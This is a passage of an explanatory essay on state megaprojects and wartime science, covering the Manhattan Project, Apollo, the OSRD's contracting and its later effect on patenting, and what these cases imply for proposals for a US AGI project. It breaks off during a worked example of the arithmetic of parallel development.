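# State-Run Megaprojects and Wartime Science: How They Worked and What They Imply for an AGI Project

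## What a state megaproject is, and the main cases

A state megaproject is a very large technical effort that a government pays for to obtain one stated product, such as an atomic bomb, a landing on the Moon, or the sequence of human DNA. The Manhattan Project, a secret US Army program that ran from 1942 to 1946, produced the first atomic bombs. Apollo, run by the US space agency NASA, put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. After the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union and China carried out similar projects to get their own. In the same decades, governments also paid for, or relied on, research organizations with no planned end date, including the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T.

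Before the Second World War, the largest projects in the world mostly cost millions of dollars. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) credits the Manhattan Project with the jump to billions, followed by Apollo. The first known use of the word "megaproject" was in 1976. Flyvbjerg defines megaprojects broadly as projects that typically cost a billion dollars or more, take many years, involve many public and private parties and affect millions of people. This definition includes high-speed railways and Olympic Games. A narrower definition is more useful for weapons and spacecraft. In this sense, a megaproject is a single technical effort, usually costing billions of today's dollars, that one sponsor directs toward a stated end product.

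Mission-oriented research is a wider category, covering research that a sponsor funds to reach a goal the sponsor has set, rather than research whose questions the scientists choose. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, count Manhattan and Apollo as unusual examples. Most mission-oriented research, such as government-funded work on farming, disease or defense, continues year after year, but Manhattan and Apollo each aimed at one technical capability and ended once they achieved it. The federal government supplied all their research money, and the agency that paid was also the user. People have since used the word "mission" even more loosely. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* points to the lack of a clear definition and the risk of "mission-washing".

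A catch-up project tries to reproduce something a rival has already shown to be possible. Its leaders know from the start that the thing can be done, which a pioneer has to find out. The physicists of the Manhattan Project did not know that an atomic bomb would work until their test in New Mexico in July 1945. Soviet leaders knew it a few weeks later, without a test of their own.

### One name for several kinds of effort

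In a megaproject everyone works on parts of one product, and a single missing part can hold up the whole. People who call for a "new Manhattan Project" often want a different kind of effort. Mobilizing scientists means setting many of them to work on many problems at once, as Britain and the United States did in the Second World War with radar, medicines and explosives, and each result is useful whether or not the others arrive. A standing research organization such as DARPA or Bell Labs has no product to finish, and its managers take up new problems as old ones close. The way the work ends is a good guide to the kind of effort, because a megaproject can stop once its product is finished. NASA's budget proposal in 1973, quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, reported that Apollo had met its objectives and added, "FY 1974 funding is not required."

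In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein lists causes for which people have wanted a new Manhattan Project, including cancer, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. A 2009 bill in Congress called for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence". Its seven goals ranged from cheaper alternative-fuel cars to nuclear fusion and a way to keep radioactive waste harmless for 5,000 years, which made it a mobilization under a megaproject's name. The House rejected the bill's text, offered as an amendment, by 256 votes to 172.

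*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a report for Congress, puts federal spending on energy technology research at $118 billion over 35 years, against $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for Manhattan, all in 2008 dollars. Most observers rate the energy programs of the 1970s as the least successful of the three. Slow spending does not explain the gap well, since the energy programs averaged $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, the same as Apollo. Stine points instead to differences in threat, goal and customer. Manhattan and Apollo each answered a military rival, had a single goal and delivered to the government. The energy programs answered a mainly economic threat, pursued at least three goals that sometimes conflicted, and had to please private buyers. Because all three factors favored Manhattan and Apollo over the energy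 programs, a comparison of only these three cases cannot show which factors explain the gap.

Research is not the main part of a megaproject. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80 percent of the $1.89 billion the project had spent by the end of 1945 went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the weapon, received 4 percent. Almost three-quarters of all the money was spent on what the accounts call "plant", probably construction and large one-off purchases. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

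### The main cases

The table below compares six projects with two standing organizations. The Manhattan Project total comes from Stine and covers 1942 to 1946. Its range in recent dollars comes from the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* and varies with the price index used. The Apollo total comes from *A new accounting for Apollo*, in which Dreier rebuilt the program's accounts from NASA's old budget submissions to Congress. The conversion to 2025 dollars comes from The Planetary Society.

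| Case | Sponsor | Dates | Cost in money of the day | Cost in recent dollars | Staff | End product | Working example at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US Army | 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | $30–50 billion | 125,310 at peak (June 1944) | Atomic bombs and the plants to make them | No |
| Soviet bomb | Soviet state | 1943–49 | – | – | About 600,000 over the whole project, by one estimate | Atomic bomb | Not at first; yes from 1945 |
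| Two Bombs, One Satellite | Chinese state | Mid-1950s to 1970 | – | – | Spread over ministries, army and Academy of Sciences | Nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite | Yes |
| Apollo | NASA | 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | $309 billion | Roughly 410,000–430,000 at peak, for all of NASA | People on the Moon and safely back | No |
| Naval reactors | US Navy and Atomic Energy Commission | Late 1940s onward | – | – | Small head office, with contractors doing the building | Nuclear-powered submarine (first launched 1954) | No |
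| Human Genome Project | US government, with British and other partners | 1990–2003 | About $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | Roughly $6 billion | Spread over centers in six countries | Sequence of human DNA | No |
| DARPA | US Department of Defense | 1958 onward | Annual budget | – | A few hundred | None fixed | Does not apply |
| Bell Labs | AT&T | 1925 onward | Annual budget | – | Over 20,000 at peak | None fixed | Does not apply |

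A dash marks cases where a total in dollars would mislead. Soviet and Chinese planners set their own prices, so a dollar figure would depend largely on the exchange rate chosen. The naval reactor program continued as a permanent office after delivering its submarine, so in its later years it belongs with DARPA and Bell Labs.

Some staff figures count the people present in one month, while others count everyone who ever took part. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found both kinds of figure in a once-secret personnel report. The project grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to its peak 22 months later, but about a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, left every month, and contractors made around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. He estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by the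 time it was used, or about 0.4 percent of Americans. The Soviet figure of 600,000, which he passes on without vouching for it, also covers the whole project and equals about 0.35 percent of Soviet citizens. Comparing it with the American peak of 125,000 would wrongly suggest that the Soviet Union needed five times as many people.

For Apollo, *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* counts 376,700 contractor employees in 1965 and 36,000 civil servants in 1966. NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a peak of 433,000, including the universities. That peak covers all of NASA's work, and lunar work took about 60 percent of the agency's spending over the life of the program.

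### Comparing costs across eras

Price indexes are poorly suited to this sort of comparison. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* converts $1.89 billion in wartime spending to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Stine converts a larger sum, $2.2 billion, to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices rose between 1996 and 2008, so her figure should be well above the Brookings one, but the two are almost the same because the sources used different indexes.

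Estimates of Apollo's cost also depend on the price index, and they start from different nominal totals. Stine's total is $19.4 billion, which she took from a table on NASA's history website. Dreier advises against using that table because it leaves out early spending on the Saturn rockets and includes money for tests that NASA probably never paid for. His own total is $25.8 billion. Stine's index would convert that to about $130 billion in 2008 dollars, while Dreier uses NASA's index for aerospace work and gets $264 billion in 2019 dollars. Inflation between 2008 and 2019 accounts for only a small part of the difference.

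The alternative is to measure how much of its output the country gave up for the project. This means dividing the project's spending in a year by that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produced, and then multiplying the share by today's GDP to get a present-day equivalent.

Manhattan Project spending peaked in 1944 at $939 million, or 0.42 percent of that year's US GDP of about $224 billion. The highest month was August, at $111 million. The 1944 spending figures come from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, whose monthly accounts the biographer Stan Norris posted under Wellerstein's article on staffing. Stine also puts the peak at 0.4 percent of GDP but dates it to 1946. That must be a slip, because the project spent only $281 million that year, or 0.12 percent of GDP. Brookings takes 1944 as the peak year too.

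Stine puts Apollo's peak at 0.4 percent of GDP, in fiscal year 1966. Dreier's yearly spending figures give 0.41 percent for that year ($3.33 billion out of a GDP of about $813 billion), but put the peak in fiscal 1964, at 0.46 percent ($3.17 billion out of about $685 billion). These shares are approximate because the government's fiscal year then ran from July to June, but they are close enough to support Stine's main result that the two projects reached about the same peak.

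The Manhattan Project took 1 percent of federal spending in its peak year and Apollo took 2.2 percent, because Washington was spending about 40 percent of GDP in 1944 and less than 20 percent in 1966. Apollo was therefore more conspicuous in the budget, and its funding had to survive open debate in Congress. The bomb was a small part of the war budget and cost less than the B-29 bomber program, which cost about $3 billion according to the Veterans Breakfast Club.

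Peak spending does not reflect how long a project lasted. Manhattan's yearly shares of GDP add up to about 1 percent of one year's GDP. Dreier calculates that Apollo's add up to $641 billion in the 2019 economy, or about 3 percent of a year's GDP. By this measure, Apollo took three times as much as Manhattan, over nearly three times as many years. In the table's recent-dollar figures, Apollo cost six to ten times as much, but much of that difference comes from the indexes used to convert the figures.

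In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, 0.4 percent of GDP is about $120 billion a year. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives a rounder figure of $100 billion and describes it as each project's annual spending. That was the spending at each project's peak, and Apollo's average over fourteen years was about half as much. Matching the share of GDP also doesn't guarantee that a sponsor can get what the project needs, such as engineers.

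### Why the cases matter now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, although definitions differ. Since 2024, American officials and advisers have compared the pursuit of AGI, and of AI in general, to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, whose department inherited the Manhattan Project's plants, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks that nuclear comparisons are misleading AI policy.

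Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Martell, once the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, would rather copy Apollo, which was civilian and public, because they think a secret military program would concentrate power, lose the public's trust and provoke a race with China. But the program they describe has seven objectives, including the spread of AI through small businesses, a national data infrastructure, new power stations and diplomacy with China. Many agencies, states and firms would use the results. It hardly resembles Apollo by the criteria of Foray and colleagues, and looks much more like the energy programs in Stine's comparison. The program may still be sound policy, but Apollo's success is weak evidence for it.

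A whole project makes a poor precedent because it is easy to overlook the conditions it depended on. It is safer to examine each part separately, such as a form of contract, a chain of command or a secrecy rule, and ask what it did, what it depended on, and whether that condition holds for AGI.

The agency that paid for the bomb or the Moon rocket was also its only user, so officials could fix the specification and stop when they had met it. If AGI turns out to be a general-purpose technology, as Chessen and Martell expect, it will have customers everywhere, and a project would have a single customer only if a government wanted a system for its own use. An AGI project may also lack a clear finish. Anyone could see whether astronauts had come back from the Moon, but an AGI project would have to define success before it could claim it. Of these conditions, fear of a rival carries over most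 easily, with China in the place of Germany or the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project's founders were mistaken about their rival, however, since Germany never committed the resources for a true bomb program.

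## How Britain and the United States put scientists to work in the war

The wartime mobilization of science in Britain and the United States depended on how well it connected researchers, the officials who controlled funding and the officers who would use the results. Britain made those connections first, in air defense.

### Radar and the Dowding system

In January 1935 the Air Ministry, which ran the Royal Air Force, set up a small committee on air defense under Henry Tizard, a chemist who headed Imperial College London. A ministry official had asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio researcher, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its pilot. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that no transmitter could supply enough power, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect. Hugh Dowding, the air marshal then in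 charge of the ministry's research, wanted a demonstration before he released money. On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt and Wilkins used a BBC transmitter at Daventry to detect a bomber about eight miles away, and Dowding funded further work.

When war began in September 1939, Britain had about twenty radar stations, called Chain Home, along its south and east coasts. They could detect a high-flying bomber up to about 100 miles away, but their readings of height and numbers were rough, and they could not follow aircraft inland. Dowding, who took over Fighter Command in 1936, built an organization that made these readings usable. The stations telephoned their reports to a filter room at his headquarters, where staff combined overlapping reports into a single track for each raid and passed the tracks to operations rooms around the country. Regional commanders decided which squadrons to send up,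 and controllers at the main airfields radioed a course and height to the pilots. Once the raiders crossed the coast, volunteers with binoculars took over the tracking.

The RAF rehearsed much of this before the radar chain was ready. In trials that began at Biggin Hill airfield in 1936 at Tizard's urging, controllers practiced guiding fighters toward bombers from position reports alone. Tizard gave them a rule they could apply by eye. The controller drew a line from the fighter to the bomber and sent the fighter off at the same angle to that line as the bomber's course. The two courses formed the equal sides of a triangle, so aircraft flying at equal speeds would meet at its tip. Germany also had good radar in 1939, and some of its sets were more refined than Chain Home, but it had no comparable system for turning radar reports into orders to fighters.

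Scientists who studied how the RAF used radar reports called their work operational research, meaning the analysis of military operations using data from those operations. The physicist Patrick Blackett, a member of Tizard's committee, took the method to Anti-Aircraft Command in 1940 and to Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, in 1941. Coastal Command aircrews set their depth charges to explode about 100 feet down because they assumed a submarine would have dived by the time the charges fell. Working from the attack records, Blackett's colleague E. J. Williams pointed out that a submarine that had dived that deep had also had time to turn, so the crew no longer knew where it was. Attacks had a real chance only against submarines at or near the surface, and charges set for 100 feet exploded too far below those. Williams recommended setting the existing charges to about 25 feet, and the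 command agreed. Sinkings per attack rose, although stronger explosives introduced in the same period account for some of the gain.

### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, the country house where Britain's codebreakers moved in 1939, began the war with fewer than 200 staff. By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked there, roughly three-quarters of them women. Much of the growth came from the use of codebreaking machines. The bombe, which Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved, drew on earlier Polish work. It tested possible settings of the German Enigma cipher machine against a guessed fragment of the message and rejected those that led to a contradiction. The first one ran in March 1940, and by the end of the war Britain had built more than 200. Each needed operators around the clock, and Bletchley also needed typists, translators and clerks to handle the messages the bombes helped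 decrypt.

The codebreakers could not get the staff they needed through ordinary channels, because the officials who allocated staff did not know what the work was. In October 1941 Turing, Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry wrote directly to Churchill, who had visited them a few weeks earlier. A punched-card section had stopped its night shifts for lack of about twenty untrained clerks, which delayed the breaking of naval keys by at least twelve hours a day. Another group needed about twenty typists. Milner-Barry carried the letter to Downing Street himself. Churchill ordered that they get what they wanted on extreme priority and marked his note "Action this day". Within a month the head of the secret service reported that he was taking every possible measure.

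Appealing to Churchill could solve a shortage of typists because he already valued the intelligence Bletchley produced. Colossus, an electronic machine for attacking the teleprinter cipher that carried messages between senior German commanders, had a harder start. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, proposed building it with more than 1,500 valves. Senior people at Bletchley doubted that so many valves would run reliably, but Flowers went ahead at the Post Office's research station with its director's backing. The machine was working at Bletchley early in 1944, and ten were running by the end of the war. If Bletchley had held the only budget, Colossus would have come later or not at all.

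### The Tizard Mission and the American agency

By the summer of 1940 Britain had promising devices but too few factories to make them. Tizard led a mission to the United States that autumn with blueprints, data and prototypes to exchange for American work. The most important item was the cavity magnetron, which John Randall and Harry Boot had built at Birmingham University a few months earlier. It produced strong radio pulses at a wavelength of about ten centimeters, compared with more than ten meters for Chain Home. Antennas could therefore be small enough to fit inside an aircraft instead of requiring tall masts.

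According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, brought President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on 12 June 1940. Roosevelt created the committee fifteen days later. Its eight members included the presidents of Harvard and MIT, the head of Bell Labs, and one representative each from the Army and Navy. A year later Roosevelt placed it inside a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could also pay for engineering development and medical research and had its own funding from Congress.

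OSRD employed 850 full-time staff at its peak and spent $536 million, less than a third of what the Manhattan Project had spent by the end of 1945. It funded work on radar, rockets, submarine detection, medicines and dozens of other subjects, as well as the early research on the atomic bomb, which it handed to the Army in 1943. Bush's access to Roosevelt helped when other agencies resisted. The Naval Research Laboratory saw the new committee as a competitor, and Bush got around it by winning over other Navy offices.

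### From problem to contract

At its first meeting in July 1940, the committee decided to contract research out instead of doing it in its own laboratories. The federal government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture, so Bush's staff had to invent the contracting procedure. Much of the evidence for how it worked comes from insider accounts, notably the administrative history by OSRD's secretary, Irvin Stewart. Gross and Sampat caution that these insiders had policy aims of their own.

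An idea for a weapon could come from OSRD's scientists, the armed services or an Allied government. A section of civilian specialists worked it into a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals at weekly meetings and sent them to Bush, who made the final decision and could approve urgent requests immediately. In medicine, laboratories submitted their own proposals. The National Research Council had more than thirty expert panels that gave these proposals letter grades, and OSRD usually funded the ones they recommended.

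In the summer of 1940, the committee surveyed universities about their staff and equipment to find contractors, and it later surveyed industry. It preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment, because they could start soonest. Ten states received 90 percent of the money. Bush and his colleagues expected criticism for this and accepted it for the sake of speed.

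The contract contained little detail. A contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and deliver a final report by a stated date, and chose its own methods. Contracts were short, often around six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. That gave OSRD a regular chance to stop weak work without defining success in advance. Reviewers could clear a project within a week, and most contractors started on a letter of intent weeks or months before signing the contract.

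OSRD repaid the cost of research and added an allowance for overheads, such as buildings and administration, which was new in federal funding. NBER's *Indirect Cost Recovery in Research Funding* gives the rates as 50 percent of direct costs for universities and 100 percent for firms. AIP's *CRS Report* (1994), which summarizes a history by Congress's research service, puts the university rate at up to 50 percent of salaries and wages. For a project with $100,000 in direct costs, including $60,000 in pay, a university would receive $50,000 for overheads under the first rule and at most $30,000 under the second.

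Patents caused the most trouble. The first contracts let the NDRC decide who would own any invention, on the principle that the public should own what it paid for. Several companies refused to sign because they had spent years of their own money on the same subjects and could end up barred from using an invention that the government had licensed to their competitors. After long negotiations, the committee offered a second clause. It gave the company first claim on the patent, but the company had to report every invention and give the government a permanent free license for military and defense uses. The committee had tried and failed to get a license for all government uses. It kept the original clause for medicine and for the large new university laboratories, where the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff.

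### Getting devices to the troops

Radar went through the whole process, from the magnetron to factory production. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which was given a deliberately misleading name, opened in November 1940 with about twenty scientists, several months before MIT had a final contract. By January it was testing radar sets on the roof. It grew to nearly 4,000 people and contributed to more than 100 radar systems. Its leaders first assumed that they could hand a working model to a manufacturer, but few companies had the experience to build one in quantity. Firms then sent engineers to the laboratory to learn each device and draw up plans, and the laboratory's researchers kept working on the device in the factory. As with the atomic bomb, production took most of the money. By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, over five times OSRD's entire spending on research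 and development.

Troops also had to learn what a new device could do. Military testers working on their own misused equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from trials. OSRD began sending scientists into the field with new equipment to keep soldiers from giving up on it after an early fault or using it for jobs it could not do. Liaison officers from the services followed each project from start to large-scale purchase, but they changed posts so often that OSRD never fully solved the problem of keeping them informed.

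Secrecy restricted the use of the proximity fuze, another subject of the Tizard exchange, even after it had been produced. The fuze was a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell that detonated the shell near its target, so a gunner no longer needed a direct hit or an exactly timed fuze. The radio had to survive firing, which subjected it to up to about 20,000 times the force of gravity. OSRD gave the work to a section under the physicist Merle Tuve, which later moved to a new laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. An American cruiser used the fuzes to shoot down an aircraft in January 1943. For most of the war, however, Allied commanders allowed their use only where the enemy would not recover an unexploded shell, and ground troops in Europe did not fire them at German forces until December 1944.

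The difficulty with penicillin was production. The Oxford scientist Howard Florey came to the United States in 1941 because British companies, strained by the war, could not make enough for trials. OSRD's medical committee backed two routes, growing the drug from mold and synthesizing it chemically. It did little research of its own on the mold route. It brought reluctant companies together, secured antitrust waivers so they could share methods, helped them get equipment, and ran the clinical trials, which collected reports on more than 10,000 patients. The companies paid for their own development, and other wartime agencies later helped them build large plants.

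Monthly penicillin output rose from 40 million units in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At about a million units per patient, that was enough to treat about 40 people a month at first and 650,000 at the end. Attempts to synthesize the drug chemically failed during the war. Parallel development usually saves time, but here the work on synthesis may have slowed production by fermentation, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make worthless.

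Researchers in OSRD's search for a malaria drug tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, but the drug that protected the troops, atabrine, had been on sale before the war. Researchers established that it was safe, and General MacArthur in effect ordered his soldiers to take it. Chloroquine, the program's best new drug, came too late for the war and became a standard treatment afterward.

Gross and Sampat consider OSRD a better model than the Manhattan Project for crises that raise many problems at once, such as a pandemic. Their earlier paper, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021), sets out the choices such an effort faces, including whether leaders or researchers set priorities, how widely to spread the money, and who gets the patents. OSRD's choices suited a military buyer that wanted the results and could order its people to use them. The energy programs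 of the 1970s had no such buyer. OSRD also drew on decades of earlier science. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped run it, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis.

### Long-run effects on American invention

OSRD closed after the war, but its spending had a lasting effect on where Americans invented things. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, compiled OSRD's archival records of 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors and matched the resulting patents to the full US patent record. Including patents from the Manhattan Project and other sources, they identified 3,137 patented inventions that OSRD had funded. They then divided the country into clusters, each pairing one county with one field of technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD rate, the share of patents filed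 between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. In Middlesex communications, the rate was 45.5 percent.

Their main estimate follows each cluster's patents from 1930 to 1970:

ln(patents in year t) = β(t) × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect absorbs permanent differences between places, and the year effect absorbs national ups and downs. β(t) measures how much more patenting grew in clusters with a high OSRD rate than in clusters with a low one, compared with 1930. If OSRD had picked places where patenting was already growing faster, β would have risen before the war. Instead, it stayed close to zero until 1940, jumped during the war, fell back, and then climbed through the 1950s and 1960s.

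Gross and Sampat report that doubling the OSRD rate was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. Those figures are probably a little high, because their tables treat the coefficient as the percentage gain from a doubling. In this kind of equation, a doubling multiplies patents by 2 raised to the power of the coefficient. For patents without government funding, the coefficient of 0.221 for 1965–70 implies a gain of about 17 percent, not 22. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were filing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

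Patents that cited OSRD's inventions and later patents by OSRD's own contractors explain little of the growth. Clusters that received little government research money after the war gained about as much as those that received a lot. The growth came largely from other firms, some of which had moved in from elsewhere while others were patenting for the first time. This fits the idea that a concentration of skilled people and companies attracts more of both. The gains were mostly in electronics and almost entirely in counties that ranked in the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s, so OSRD strengthened existing centers of invention rather than creating new ones.

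The design measures gaps between places, not national gains. If a company moved its laboratory from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap would widen without any additional invention. Clusters with little OSRD funding did lose patents after the war, so some of the effect probably came from such moves. A separate comparison addresses the national question. In the fields OSRD funded most heavily, American patenting grew over 50 percent more after the war than patenting in Britain and France. That suggests a real shift in what Americans invented, although the war may have damaged British and French work in those fields more than in others.

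OSRD also picked the strongest laboratories, and military factories were expanding at the same time. Either fact could explain the later differences between places. The flat trend before 1940 and Gross and Sampat's checks on wartime production make these explanations less likely but do not exclude them. A larger problem for anyone who wants to copy OSRD is that every funded cluster dealt with the same agency. The comparison can show what happened where OSRD funded more research, but it cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the flexible contract, the patent clauses or the close contact with users. Gross and Sampat believe the combination mattered, an interpretation based on the history of places like the Radiation Laboratory. They also warn that the American research system is now far larger and more global than it was in 1940, when a few hundred million dollars could transform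 a field.

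## The Manhattan Project: one authority, several methods at once

The atomic bomb began as one of many projects at Vannevar Bush's research agency. By 1942 it needed factories that the agency had neither the staff nor the authority to build, so in June President Roosevelt approved a plan for production plants and brought in the Army Corps of Engineers to build them.

For a few months the two organizations ran side by side. Bush's S-1 Committee (S-1 was code for the uranium work) directed the science, and Colonel James Marshall of the Engineers handled land and construction. Marshall knew no nuclear physics and moved cautiously. The scientists wanted to buy a site in Tennessee at once, but he put off the purchase for further study. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, no one could settle such disagreements, which made it harder to get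 scarce materials.

### One officer and two small committees

In September 1942 Bush and the Army agreed to put one officer in charge of the whole project. The Army chose Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. Within two days he moved to buy the Tennessee site, which became Oak Ridge.

Roosevelt left broad policy to a Top Policy Group of the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Bush's deputy James Conant. Below it, War Secretary Henry Stimson created a Military Policy Committee to supervise Groves. Stimson had considered seven or nine members but settled on three, one each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's agency, after Groves objected that a large committee would slow him down. According to a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Stimson named Bush chairman at a meeting on 23 September. The Nuclear Museum says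 Bush expected the committee to give scientists better access to decisions than they had under Marshall. Groves ran everything below that level, including research, construction and security.

### Materials and money

The War Production Board, which controlled the output of American industry, rated each war program, and factories had to fill higher-rated orders first. According to the purchasing history written by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army unit behind the project, the project received an AA-3 rating in July 1942, the same as ordinary war construction. A higher rating would have attracted attention, and the military chiefs were keeping AA-1 and AA-2 for programs such as aircraft, landing craft and rubber. The project did not reach AA-1 until July 1944, though accounts often credit Groves with a top priority rating for everything it bought.

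On 26 September 1942, Groves obtained the power to assign AAA, the highest priority rating, to any single item he could not otherwise get in time. By his own later account, he had threatened to tell Roosevelt to abandon the project if the Board refused. No other program had this power. One officer in Washington issued the ratings and reported each to the Board within 24 hours, without the detailed justification it normally required. Early in 1943 the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already carried AA-1. An AAA rating moved the project ahead of them. Through March 1946 the project used AAA on about $77 million of purchases, equal to only 4 percent of what it had spent by the end of 1945. Even so, from October 1944 through February 1945 it accounted for 41 percent of the value of all AAA ratings nationwide.

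Much of the purchasing staff's work was finding ways around shortages. Copper for the Y-12 magnets was also needed to make shells, so the Treasury lent the project about 14,700 tons of silver to use instead. In early 1944 Los Alamos asked for seventy machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. Groves's officers learned that an aircraft plant on Long Island was losing its contracts, so they posted a man inside to stop other agencies from taking its tools and kept Army trucks ready to move them.

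The money was as hard to hide as the materials, a problem that Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, called constant. Patterson, the under secretary of war, told Stimson that the funds had come from the Corps of Engineers' budget and from a general fund for "Expediting Production" that Patterson controlled. When the War Department asked Congress for more, officials described the project in general terms to a House subcommittee in secret session. Stimson had also spoken with the Speaker and other leaders. Congress therefore funded the project, but few members knew what they were paying for.

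### Who built what

The table shows spending at each of the main sites through 1945, using the accounts that Brookings published. The first three sites listed were at Oak Ridge.

| Site | Task | Main research base | Main contractors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion | Columbia University | Kellex (design), J. A. Jones (construction), Union Carbide (operation) | $512 million |
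| Y-12 | Enriching uranium with magnets | University of California, Berkeley | Stone & Webster (design and construction), Tennessee Eastman (operation) | $478 million |
| S-50 | Slightly enriching uranium by thermal diffusion | Naval Research Laboratory | H. K. Ferguson | $16 million |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | University of Chicago | DuPont (all stages) | $390 million |
| Los Alamos | Designing and assembling the bombs | Its own staff | University of California (administration) | $74 million |

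Army engineers bought the land, supervised the contractors and found labor and materials. University laboratories worked out the physics and chemistry, and companies turned the results into plants. The government paid the companies under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which covered their costs and added a fee agreed in advance, because no firm could have quoted a price for a plant that nobody had designed. Since the fee was fixed, a company earned nothing extra by running up the bill, but it also had little financial reason to hold costs down. DuPont, which Senate investigators had accused of profiteering from the First World War, took a fee of one dollar.

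The companies also brought engineering judgment. Eugene Wigner's group of physicists at Chicago designed a Hanford reactor with about 1,500 fuel tubes. DuPont's engineers increased the number to 2,004 to allow for unforeseen problems, although some of the physicists thought the company too conservative. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, it lost power within hours because xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The operators loaded the extra tubes, which added enough uranium to overcome the loss.

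### Several routes, and no time for pilots

Only 0.72 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and about 1 percent heavier. Each separation method had to use that small difference in weight. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones follow a tighter curve into a separate collector. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through a porous barrier thousands of times, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Making plutonium avoided this difficulty. A reactor turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can separate from the uranium because it is a different element.

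In the spring of 1942 five methods of making bomb material were still under consideration. Conant wrote to Bush that they looked equally promising, but that unforeseeable delays might make some take six months or a year longer than others. Dropping some of them could therefore mean unknowingly choosing a slower one. The management scholar Sylvain Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, uses this letter to explain the project's parallel development, the pursuit of several technical routes to the same end at once. By the end of 1942 the project's leaders had narrowed the field to electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and plutonium. The plutonium route complemented the other two because its risks were different. Uranium was familiar but very hard to separate, while plutonium was easier to separate but almost unknown.

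Groves also built before the research was finished, which engineers call concurrency. On 5 October 1942 he asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the material needed for a bomb was. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was correct within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. By November the project had nevertheless decided to skip the pilot stage and go directly from research to full-scale plants, although Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did not achieve the first chain reaction until December.

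Building plants while their technology was still being developed caused expensive rework. In late 1943 Y-12's first magnets short-circuited, and Groves had to send them back to Milwaukee to be rebuilt. At K-25, construction was well under way before anyone had a satisfactory barrier. In January 1944 Groves switched to a new type of barrier, and a factory in Illinois had to strip out the production line it had installed for the old one.

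### The arithmetic of parallel development

Suppose each of three methods has a 50 percent chance of working in time, and the failure of one has no bearing on the others. A project that picks one method has a 50 percent chance. If it pursues all three, it fails only when every one fails, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The chance that at least one works is therefore 87.5 percent. With *n* independent methods, each with probability *p* of success, the chance is:

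1 − (1 − p)^n

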